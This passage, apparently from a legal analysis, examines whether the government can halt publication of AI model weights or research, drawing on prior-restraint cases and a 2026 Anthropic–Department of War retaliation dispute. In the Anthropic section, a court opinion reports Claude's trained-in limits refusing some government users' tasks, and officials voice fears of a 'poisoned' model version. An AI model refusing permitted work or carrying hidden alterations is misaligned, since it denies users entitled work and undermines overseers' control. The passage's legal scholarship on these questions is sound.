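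In United States v. Progressive, Judge Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers case on three grounds. The papers were historical, the government had shown little danger from them beyond embarrassment, and no statute like the Atomic Energy Act covered them. He was wrong about the danger, since Justice White had expected substantial damage and Justice Stewart had agreed with officials that some of the documents should not be published. The statute is a much better distinction, although Warren said he would have granted the injunction without it.

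Warren also relied on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly silenced the magazine, a later court could correct the mistake, but if he wrongly allowed publication, he might contribute to a nuclear war. This argument is serious, but it is hard to reconcile with Stewart's test, which asked whether the damage would "surely" follow. Warren found that the article "could" speed up another country's work, and he wrote of the "likelihood" of direct, immediate and irreparable injury. If a judge may lower the required probability whenever the possible harm is severe enough, the government can win with much weaker evidence.

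### How the case collapsed, and what that means for weights

The injunction lasted about six months. According to the Free Speech Center, Warren's later opinion on whether to lift it was classified, and the defendants could not read it. Meanwhile, others tried to show that the information was no longer secret. *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine's account of the case, counts more than 25 publications and broadcasts in the court record that had revealed part of the disputed information.

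Charles Hansen, a programmer interested in nuclear weapons, then described the bomb's design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The government obtained an order against one of the newspapers, the *Daily Californian*. On 16 September the *Press Connection* in Madison printed the full letter with a diagram. The Justice Department gave up in court the next day but said it might still bring criminal charges. The Seventh Circuit lifted the injunction, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. According to a newspaper report of the time, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, officials believed that some information had leaked from the government's own secret filings in the case.

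Weights would be even harder to contain once a copy leaked. Readers of Hansen's letter had to judge whether an amateur had got the physics right, but anyone who downloads leaked weights has the same file as the lab and can test it by running it. An order against the lab would do little to keep that file from anyone determined to find it. Justice Marshall noted in 1971 that courts traditionally refuse to issue useless orders, and Justice White doubted that an injunction could do much good once many unauthorized people had the documents.

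A leak would not automatically end the government's case. Even if a few criminals had traded stolen weights on a private forum, an official release would give the model to millions of other people. Warren similarly distinguished scattered facts from a clear, complete account of them. But the government would have to show who could get the model only through the lab's release, and what those people could do with it.

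The lab's argument is less certain if a rival has published a different model with similar abilities. Hansen's letter, though not a copy of Morland's article, disclosed much the same information, and its publication ended the case for that reason. A lab in Case A, where the agency forbids it to post its weights, could therefore offer test results for open-weight models that attackers already have. The government might reply that even a temporary delay is useful. Warren thought a delay could be worthwhile even if other countries would eventually build the bomb, and software companies could use three months to fix flaws that a new model can find. But this argument justifies delay only until rivals catch up or the companies finish their fixes, so a judge who accepted it should set an early date for reviewing the order.

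### Secrecy accepted by contract

Former intelligence officers have much weaker protection against prior restraint. Victor Marchetti, a former CIA employee, had signed agreements not to reveal classified information. When he planned to write about the agency, the government got an injunction requiring him to submit his work for review. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit upheld the injunction but limited it to classified information that was not already public, and told the CIA to review manuscripts promptly. Marchetti's book came out in 1974 with blank spaces where the agency had made cuts.

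Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had served in Saigon, published a book in 1977 about the American withdrawal from Vietnam. He had promised to let the CIA review anything he wrote about the agency before publication, but he did not submit the book. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still let the government take his profits from the book and require him to submit future manuscripts. The Court relied on his agreement and the position of trust he had held, and added that the CIA could have placed reasonable restrictions on its employees' publications even without an express agreement.

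Neither reason applies to a lab that trains a model with its own money, data and staff, because the lab has not promised silence and the government did not entrust it with the secret. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justices Stewart and Marshall similarly distinguished between officials guarding their own documents and disciplining their own employees, which they accepted, and stopping a newspaper from publishing.

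The decisions could still matter to labs that work with the government. An engineer with a security clearance who helps test a model on classified networks must protect what she learns there. A company could also sign a testing agreement promising not to release a model before officials approve it. But agreeing to give testers access does not necessarily mean agreeing to wait for their permission, so the company's obligations would depend on the agreement's wording. Officials could not turn *Snepp* into a general licensing power just by telling every developer to sign such an agreement.

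### Karn and the two forms of the same code

Export rules give the government another way to stop publication, because an agency can apply them without first persuading a judge. In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that prints the source code of several encryption programs, and a disk containing the same code. The department allowed the book to be exported but classified the disk as a munition.

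Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government in *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), which concerned limits on exporting a disk of encryption source code that had also been printed in a book. He assumed that the First Amendment covered the disk but applied intermediate scrutiny, because officials were concerned about foreign use of the programs and not about Karn's opinions. He also declined to second-guess their assessment of the danger. Karn's lawyers complained that officials claimed the power to stop the book too, and had allowed its export only as a favour.

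Karn appealed, but while the appeal was pending the government moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back in 1997 without deciding who was right, and later changes to the rules ended the dispute. The case is a weak precedent for treating electronic files differently from print. Anyone could have typed in the code from the book, though a disk saved foreign users that work. The difference would be much greater for model weights, because typing in billions of numbers by hand is impractical.

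### The Fifth Circuit and the gun files

Defense Distributed's gun files had been online for about five months when the State Department wrote to the company on 8 May 2013. Officials said the files might be technical data under the arms-export rules, and the company might have needed permission to make them available to foreigners. The company took the files down and applied for approval, but people had already downloaded them hundreds of thousands of times, and copies stayed up on other sites. The government took nearly two years to rule on the applications. In the meantime, the company sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, which a Texas judge refused.

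In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, Davis (2016), writing for two of three Fifth Circuit judges, affirmed the refusal to grant an injunction without deciding whether the company was likely to win on the First Amendment. He reasoned that wrongly denying the injunction would take away the company's rights for a time, but if the court wrongly granted it, the company would post new files, foreign websites would copy them, and they "would never go away". He concluded that the trial judge could reasonably choose to avoid the permanent harm.

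An agency could use this argument in Case A, where the lab has not yet posted the weights. But the argument is too broad, because nobody can take back a published newspaper article either, and the government could make the same comparison against almost any publisher. Gurfein made the comparison in 1971 to justify a four-day delay, while Defense Distributed had already waited more than three years. Davis never had to apply the heavy presumption against prior restraints, because the company was asking for the injunction. If the State Department had needed an injunction to stop publication of the files, as the government did in the Pentagon Papers case, the department would have had the burden.

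Judge Edith Jones argued in dissent that posting a file for Americans to read is not an "export" merely because foreigners can also find it, and that the rules were a content-based prior restraint without *Freedman*'s safeguards. She also thought the evidence of danger was thin. Officials conceded that the same data could circulate in American books and at conferences, where foreigners could see it. She warned that the government might next restrict technical data on "drones, cybersecurity, or robotic devices". The Fifth Circuit (2017) declined to rehear the case, although five of its judges wanted to.

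Labs in San Francisco would face a less favorable precedent on one of Jones's points, because the Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Mak* (2012) that the arms-export statute and its rules on technical data are content-neutral. Jones replied that the Supreme Court's later decision in *Reed* had changed the law. She also noted that Mak had been convicted of trying to send submarine technology to China on disks, which is much closer to ordinary smuggling than a public posting is.

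The government settled with Defense Distributed in 2018 and agreed to let it publish its files. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (von Sohsten, 2026) reports that, according to a State Department spokesman, the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably have lost on the First Amendment. That July a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement at the request of several states. In 2020 the government moved most of these files to the Commerce Department's control, but it still required a licence to post files ready for a 3D printer or milling machine (15 C.F.R. § 734.7(c)).

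That requirement is an exception to the general rule that export controls do not apply to published software. Commerce could try to write a similar exception for model weights, and the lab in Case A would then lose one of its best arguments under the regulations. The lab could still argue that the exception violates the First Amendment. The Fifth Circuit never decided that question for gun files.

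*Stagg P.C. v. U.S. Department of State* shows how hard it is to get a ruling on licensing rules before officials enforce them. Stagg P.C., a New York law firm, sued over the need for permission to speak publicly about certain technical data after the department proposed to make that requirement explicit. In 2019, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York noted that the department had never adopted the proposal and that the parties' arguments sometimes became speculative. The firm did not get the licensing rules struck down. A lab that received a letter forbidding it to post a particular file would have a much more concrete dispute.

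### The Justice Department's own doubts

Government lawyers had similar doubts about export licensing decades before the gun-file case. In 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, examined the arms-export rules on encryption. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography* summarizes the office's conclusion that licensing cryptographic ideas without meaningful safeguards was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The office recommended clearer standards and a requirement that the government seek prompt court review.

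The State Department later proposed narrower rules, and the office answered with a distinction that would be useful in an AI case. In *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, the U.S. Department of Justice (1981) divided transfers of technical data into three groups:

1. An American company agrees to help a foreign enterprise acquire or use a technology. The government may require a licence, because the advice is part of a transaction it can regulate.
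2. A company discloses data to promote a sale. The government may probably require a licence here too, because courts give commercial advertising less protection.
3. Someone with no ties to a foreign enterprise publishes or discusses data, knowing that foreigners may use it to make weapons. A licence requirement is presumptively unconstitutional.

The office based its view of foreign business deals on *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978). Edler, an American aerospace company, had given technical help to a French firm after the State Department refused to license it. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the government could require a licence, but ordered a new trial under a narrower reading of the rules. If the data had both peaceful and military uses, prosecutors had to show that the company knew, or had reason to know, of the prohibited use.

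Four weeks later the office gave similar advice about the Commerce Department's export regulations, an earlier version of those that Lutnick used against Anthropic. In *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations*, the U.S. Department of Justice (1981) doubted that courts would let officials require a licence from a professor who taught foreign students about certain computer chips. The office also said officials could not stop a scientist from telling foreign colleagues about an experiment that might help produce another advanced product. It considered licensing defensible only for exports very likely to cause grave harm, such as giving an adversary data with direct military uses.

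The office added that the government had much more power to punish harmful disclosures afterwards than to prevent them, as White had said in 1971. A lab might therefore win the right to publish and still face prosecution if it knowingly helped a foreign army. The office also said that Commerce could advise people who were unsure about the law.

These opinions do not bind courts, and they concern information that people read. But they make it harder for the government to present a ban on publication as an ordinary use of export law. In Case C, the agency forbids researchers to publish a paper on a training method, so they fall in the third group. Open weights would too if a court treated them as speech. Selling hosted access to a foreign company under contract is closer to *Edler*. The government could probably require a licence for some such sales, although *Edler* suggests it should look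 for signs of a forbidden use before cutting off every foreign customer.

### The standard applied to Cases A and C

The government would probably lose Case C. Before the paper could do any damage, someone would have to understand the method, gather data and computing power, train a model, use it to find a flaw and attack a system whose owners had not fixed it. Each step takes time and may fail, and defenders could use the paper to find the same flaws first. The agency would therefore lack proof of immediate harm. It would also lack the statutory authorization that Warren thought so important, because no statute covers AI research the way the Atomic Energy Act covers bomb design.

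The agency's best argument comes from Warren's story about the French physicists. A short explanation of one overlooked idea can save a well-equipped rival a year, even if it is useless to everyone else. Officials would have a much better case if they had evidence that a hostile intelligence service lacked only this method than if they simply called the subject sensitive. They would still have to explain why the loss of a lead is "direct" damage. A ban on the method would also remove most of what the researchers have to say, whereas Warren could leave *The Progressive* free to argue against nuclear secrecy without the technical passages.

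Stewart's test matters in Case A only if the First Amendment covers the weights. Far fewer steps separate publication from an attack here, because a downloader with suitable hardware can run the model the same day. If the model can break into hospital networks with little human help, the harm could follow within hours, and the lab could not recall the file. Even if the First Amendment does cover the weights, a judge might well order a short delay to hear the evidence, as Gurfein did, though Brennan would have refused even that without proof. Whether the delay should become a longer ban would depend mostly on how many systems were actually at risk and whether attackers already had something nearly as good.

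### What a capability test can prove

Government testers can show what a model does under test conditions, but not directly what other people will do with it. A developer might argue that the harm is never "immediate" because someone must first decide to misuse the model.

That argument goes too far. When a newspaper prints the sailing date of a troop ship, an enemy commander still has to decide to attack, and the Supreme Court has always treated this as the clearest case for a restraint. In wartime, however, the government hardly needs to prove that the enemy wants to sink the ship. It knows who the enemy is and what the target is, and there may be no time to protect it. A capability test supplies none of these facts by itself. The government would need four further kinds of evidence:

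- Who is likely to misuse the model, for example a group that has attacked hospitals before and has the hardware to run it.
- How much the model adds to what that group can already do with other tools.
- How much work remains for the user after the model has finished.
- Whether anyone can prevent the harm in another way, such as by repairing the software first.

Tests can help most with the middle two. Suppose testers give the model an ordinary computer and a list of networks built for the experiment, and it breaks into most of them without help. That is good evidence that an attacker would have little left to do. A high score on a multiple-choice computer security exam would be much weaker evidence, because it does not show that the model can complete an attack. Testers should also compare the model with the best models already available by running them on the same task.

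The government would find it harder to justify an order based on biological risks, because even if a model explains a procedure correctly, the user still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and may need months to carry it out. A controlled study could show that novices using the model complete more of the work than novices using the internet, but not that an attack would surely follow. Brennan would not have accepted such evidence, but Warren probably would have for a sufficiently terrible weapon, since he blocked an article whose readers would still have needed a national bomb programme.

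The disagreement is over how courts should treat small chances of enormous harm. Suppose the government proves a 1 per cent chance that publishing a model's weights will lead to a million deaths. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, yet nobody could say that the damage will "surely" occur. A judge who followed Stewart literally would have to allow publication, while one who followed Warren would probably stop it. The second judge would then need some way to keep officials from winning every case by describing a remote catastrophe. The most obvious limit would be to require officials to prove the 1 per cent chance with evidence. No appeals court has yet adopted such a rule for technical publications.

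### Proposals to classify AI research

Mark and Scher discuss a law, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, that would let agencies classify dangerous AI research even when private scientists had done it. Publishing that research would carry penalties like those for publishing other classified information. As an example of useful secrecy, they describe how physicists, led by Leo Szilard, began withholding results in 1940. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain enough of.

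Szilard's case is better support for secrecy as a policy than for a power to compel secrecy. The physicists were few and agreed among themselves, and no government had to defend the decision in court. A classification statute would apply to people who disagreed with it, and Mark and Scher recognize that such a statute would be a classic prior restraint. They suggest courts might protect research by companies less than university research. That seems doubtful for a scientific paper, because the reduced protection for commercial speech applies mainly to advertising and other offers to sell.

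The Atomic Energy Act is also a weaker precedent than it looks. *Progressive* is the main test of its power over a private publisher, and the injunction in that case came from a single district judge and lasted less than a year. The Act at least covers a fairly narrow subject, the design and use of atomic weapons and the special materials they need. By contrast, a method that makes a model better at finding software flaws might also make it better at fixing them, writing ordinary programs or checking proofs. If such research were secret from the moment someone thought of it, a graduate student could break the law by posting her own notes.

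Courts would be more likely to uphold a narrower statute. It could cover a short list of results, such as a tested method for making a model design a pathogen, and exclude general work on training. Officials would have to go to court within days and prove that the result was not already public. The government can also control some research without such a statute. It can write secrecy terms into contracts for work it pays for, as it did with its own officers in *Snepp*. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can also order an inventor who applies for a patent to keep the invention secret. Neither method would apply to the researchers in Case C if they used private money and did not seek a patent.

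The main cases compare as follows:

| Case | What was restrained | Evidence offered | Outcome | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times v. United States* (1971) | Newspaper reports based on a classified war history | Officials' predictions of damage to security and diplomacy | The newspapers won, 6–3 | Yes; it remains the leading precedent |
| *United States v. Marchetti* (1972) | A former CIA officer's writing about the agency | His secrecy agreements and the classified status of the information | The government won the right to review his work | Yes; his book appeared with cuts |
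| *United States v. Progressive* (1979) | Technical parts of a hydrogen-bomb article | Sworn statements from cabinet members and scientists | Preliminary injunction for the government | No; it ended after about six months |
| *Snepp v. United States* (1980) | A former CIA officer's future writing, after he had published without review | His agreement and position of trust; no classified information claimed in his book | The government won his profits and future review | Yes |
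| *Karn v. Department of State* (1996) | Export of encryption code on a disk, but not in a book | Officials' judgment about foreign use of encryption | The government won in the district court | No; the rules changed before an appeals court decided |
| *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016) | Online posting of files for making guns | Officials' security concerns and the permanence of online copies | The company lost its request for a preliminary injunction | Partly; the 2018 settlement was blocked, and some files still need a licence |
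| *Stagg v. Department of State* (2019) | Public discussion of some technical data without permission | Mostly argument about how the rules might apply | The firm did not overturn the rules | Yes |

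## Orders meant to punish a developer, and requests that are not orders

A developer can sometimes win a First Amendment case without showing that its model is speech. If officials halt the model to punish the developer for criticizing them, it can sue for retaliation, and the speech at stake is what its executives said. Officials can also violate the First Amendment without issuing an order, by threatening a developer until it gives in. If the threats are meant to silence the developer's opinions, it again does not have to show that its model is speech. But if it claims that threats forced it to withhold the model, it must show that the First Amendment covers the release.

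### What a retaliation claim requires

The company has to establish three elements:

1. It engaged in speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects.
2. The government took action against it that was serious enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking.
3. The speech caused the action.

Causation is usually the hardest element to prove, because officials rarely admit a retaliatory motive. In the Ninth Circuit, a company must first show that its speech was a substantial motivating factor behind the order. The government must then prove that it would have issued the order anyway. Showing that it could lawfully have done so is not enough, so an agency with clear power to halt a model can still lose if it used that power to punish the company for its speech.

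### The "supply chain risk" label

Anthropic has brought two retaliation cases against the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the contract dispute that led to both. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

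On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused two days later. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth formally applied the supply chain risk label on 3 March.

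These measures did not stop Anthropic from selling Claude to the general public, so they were not halt orders. But they threatened much of its business, and Anthropic estimated they could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes for the label, and Anthropic had to challenge its use under each statute in a different court. It sued in San Francisco over the label under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, Trump's directive, and Hegseth's ban on contractors. Only the D.C. Circuit could review the label under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines a supply chain risk more broadly.

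### Why Judge Lin rejected the security rationale

Lin blocked all the measures before her with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She left the department free to stop using Claude and buy from someone else. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including retaliation. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she found that its explanation did not match the evidence:

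- *What officials wrote.* Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric". The only analysis behind the label was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- *When they wrote it.* Trump and Hegseth announced the measures the day after Amodei's public refusal. Michael dated his memo 2 March, one business day later. Before then, the department had not recorded any supply chain concern about Anthropic.
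- *How the technology works.* Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests each new version first. The government then argued that the real danger was a "poisoned" future version.
- *How officials treated Anthropic otherwise.* Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security. The day after he signed the label, Michael told Amodei by email that they were "very close here" on a contract. Officials later discussed working with the company on Mythos.

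The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term privately. Lin was not convinced, because the department had accepted the restrictions for two years and given the company a top-secret clearance. Government lawyers had also written that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the supposed danger.

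Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, partly because *Dalton v. Specter* held that exceeding statutory authority is not in itself a constitutional violation. But Lin granted a permanent injunction and an order setting aside the label, according to Techdirt's *Pete Hegseth And His Department Of Unconstitutional Revenge Lose Again In California* (2026).

### Why the D.C. Circuit disagreed

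In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other label. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September, the court upheld the label, 2–1. Judge Katsas, who had also written *Changji Esquel*, agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the label harmed the company, but he found no causal connection between the advocacy and the harm.

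Katsas's reasoning appears in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had given it a large contract anyway. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the department kept negotiating. It acted only after Anthropic had refused the contract term. Katsas thought the court could learn little from the insults in Hegseth's post, because the post also complained about that refusal.

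Katsas also answered Anthropic's technical evidence. The company may have no remote switch, but it trains its limits into each new version of Claude, and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. Those limits had already stopped Claude from doing some tasks for government users, and an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Lin had given such incidents little weight. In the incident involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the military operation.

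In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a similar case for the government, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. This uncertainty is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, which Lin allowed. It does not explain why a contractor that makes army boots should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department. The government conceded that no statute authorized that part of Hegseth's announcement.

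Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 Act covers only deliberate, deceptive subversion. She did not reach the First Amendment. Katsas read the Act to cover any supplier that controls how its product works in a way that could keep the military from using it, even if the supplier has good intentions. He said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute.

The two rulings are harder to reconcile on motive. Lin was also judging Trump's directive and the ban on contractors, which went far beyond what a supply risk could justify. But she and Katsas both had to explain a label that followed Amodei's statement of 26 February. Because that statement both made a political argument and refused to sign, the timing fits either punishment for the argument or a response to the refusal. Michael's memo is better evidence for Lin's view than the timing is, because he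 counted Anthropic's behaviour in the press as part of the risk. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) takes a position between the two rulings. It argues that punishing a company for refusing to be complicit in something is not automatically punishing its speech, but that officials had nearly admitted that Anthropic's views annoyed them.

For now, the label under the 2018 Act keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain, while Lin's ruling blocks the other measures. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026),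 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government has appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit panel ruled.

### A halt order aimed at one company

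If an agency halts one lab's model but leaves comparable models available, the lab could use that difference as evidence of retaliation. The government had conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its distrust of Anthropic to explain why it had singled the company out. An agency would have a similar problem if the lab whose model it halted had recently criticized the administration. It might have an innocent explanation, such as that testers had examined this model first, but it would need evidence for that and would be expected to deal with the other models soon.

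The D.C. Circuit's ruling would help the government less here than it did with the label. Katsas concluded that "[t]he nub of this dispute was contractual" and that the First Amendment did not make the department keep buying from Anthropic. In Case B, where an agency orders a lab to switch off a hosted model, the agency is stopping sales to other people, so it cannot say it merely declined to buy. Lin made the same distinction when she refused to apply *Pickering*, a more flexible test for the government's dealings with its employees and contractors, because she thought the government had used its power to regulate the public, not just its power as a customer.

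A retaliation claim would probably have been weaker against the June 2026 export order. Anthropic had been suing the government for three months by then, and the First Amendment protects lawsuits as well as public criticism. But Lutnick gave a security reason that did not depend on anything the company had said, and Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new model the same month. Anthropic would have needed evidence beyond the earlier dispute to show that Lutnick wanted to punish it.

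Good records would make an order much harder to attack. Lin contrasted the label with an executive order that the Ninth Circuit had allowed to stand in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026). Officials had made hostile remarks in talking points issued with that order, but the order itself contained none and had a legitimate basis in national security. An agency halting a model would be in a similar position if:

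- its technical staff had tested the model and its main rivals in the same way before anyone announced a decision;
- the official whom the rules make responsible had written the risk assessment (for the label, Michael wrote it while he was also negotiating the contract);
- it had explained why narrower measures would not work;
- it had relied on what the model could do, without citing the company's interviews or politics.

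A file like this would not protect officials who set out to punish the lab and looked for a justification later, but the lab would need emails or witnesses to show that they had. Even if the lab won, the government could try again. Lin's March injunction allowed officials to take any lawful action that had been open to them before the dispute, and an agency that lost in court over a badly made halt order could test the model properly and issue a new one.

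### When a request becomes a threat

Officials may criticize a company and urge it to change course. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court first explained when such pressure becomes censorship. Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from unsuitable reading. The commission sent distributors lists of books and magazines it considered objectionable, thanked them in advance for cooperating, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution for obscenity. A police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what the distributor had done, and the main distributor sent the books back.

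The commission said it was only giving advice, which distributors could legally ignore. Justice Brennan replied that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The Court held that the commission was running a system of prior restraints without any of the necessary safeguards.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned pressure on companies that did business with a speaker. Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates banks and insurers, and she was investigating insurance sold to members of the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. According to the NRA, she told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the NRA had described a First Amendment violation, even though some of the insurance was in fact illegal. Justice Sotomayor looked at whether a reasonable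 person would understand the official's words, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Four things help a court decide:

- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether the official has regulatory power over the listener;
- whether the listener took the words as a threat;
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

None of these settles the question alone. The sender's power, or lack of it, can outweigh the tone of a request, so even a polite request can be a threat if it comes from someone who can close the business.

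In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Court did not decide whether officials had crossed that line, because it ruled 6–3 that none of the plaintiffs had standing. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had complained that the White House and federal agencies pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had begun doing so before officials got involved, so the plaintiffs could not show that the government had caused the particular removals or was likely to cause more.

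### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Some of the circumstances point to coercion. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had taken a rival's models offline in an evening, and Fable 5 was still unavailable. Any AI company would have understood what might happen if it refused. A court could also read the BIS head's July remark about "tools at our disposal" as a threat, though he made it after OpenAI had complied.

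Other evidence suggests that officials persuaded OpenAI rather than threatened it. OpenAI has not publicly described the arrangement as the result of a threat, and the White House denied that the company needed permission. Officials may also have shared test results that worried OpenAI, which would count as persuasion. A court would need to know what officials told OpenAI, and OpenAI is better placed than anyone else outside the government to provide that evidence.

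OpenAI would still have to show that the officials were trying to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books* nobody doubted that books were speech. If the First Amendment does not cover the release of a model, a threat to prevent the release would not violate the amendment. The company might then argue that officials had threatened to use a power they did not have, but courts normally review only an agency's final decisions, and an informal conversation seldom counts as one.

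### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

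A deadline can make a promise look like a command, but it is not by itself a threat. The commitments to safety teams and auditors have much less to do with speech than a request to delay a model, because a company can meet them without changing what the model tells users. Anthropic signed four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, so it had reason to avoid another fight with the administration. But it had also supported stronger AI regulation for years, and could well have agreed to audits without any pressure.

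The accord would raise a clearer coercion problem if officials used an unrelated power to punish a company for missing a deadline. For example, Commerce might threaten export restrictions on a lab that had not hired an auditor. The lab could challenge any resulting order by arguing that Commerce lacked the legal power to issue it. The lab would have a First Amendment coercion claim only if the threat was aimed at speech, such as its public criticism of the accord or, if the Amendment covers them, its model's answers.

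### Why compliance leaves little for a court to review

A company that agrees to a request usually has no order or penalty to challenge in court. Its agreement also suggests that it acted by choice. The government may have given its reasons only by telephone, leaving no written record. The restriction may also end before a judge can act, as when OpenAI moved GPT-5.6 to general release in July. A company that wants to preserve its rights should ask officials to put the request in writing, state their legal authority and say what will happen if it refuses. If they will not, the company can at least record its objections when it complies.

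Customers could try to sue instead. In *Bantam Books*, the commission had written to the distributor, but the Court let the publishers sue because the commission had intended to suppress their books and the distributor had little reason to fight for them. A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 could also connect their loss to officials more easily than the plaintiffs in *Murthy* could, since OpenAI said openly that it had limited the preview because of the government's request.

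The customer would still have to show a First Amendment right to the model's answers and a threat behind the request. The government would point out that labs sometimes begin with small previews for their own reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. Once the model is on general sale, the customer could get an injunction only with evidence that it is likely to lose access to another model in the same way. Damages are not a realistic alternative, because in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal officers for damages over First Amendment retaliation. The customer's best chance would be to sue during the preview and ask for a quick order to preserve officials' messages to the lab.

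### Whether changing a model compels speech

Officials may ask a developer to alter a model instead of withholding it. The developer could object that this forces it to speak, citing *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). In that case, a Colorado web designer wanted to make wedding websites, but not for same-sex couples. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make her create designs expressing a message she rejected. A developer that trains a model to follow a written set of values could likewise argue that the government may not make it build one with different values. xAI made a similar argument when it claimed that Colorado's AI Act compelled speech.

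One weakness in the analogy to Smith's case is that the government is unlikely to agree that a model's billions of answers communicate its developer's message. Colorado had agreed that Smith's websites would be original, customized and expressive, and would communicate her message. A company would do best to rely on the few answers that its staff had deliberately shaped.

The constitutional objection to using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, as Hegseth threatened, depends on what the government demands. Anthropic's bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance were contract terms, and Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. An order to delete those terms would have let the military use the same model for more purposes without requiring Anthropic to write or train anything. An order to retrain Claude to help choose targets without objection would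 come closer to the compelled speech in *303 Creative*, though the government would argue that it was ordering a tool, not a message.

An ordinary halt order does not compel speech, because the developer can comply by switching the model off. If the agency offers to lift the order once the model refuses to answer certain questions, the rule against prior restraints gives the developer a better objection than compelled speech does. The compelled-speech argument would be much stronger if the agency refused to lift the order until the model gave the government's view of a disputed subject.

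## Due process: notice, evidence and a route to court

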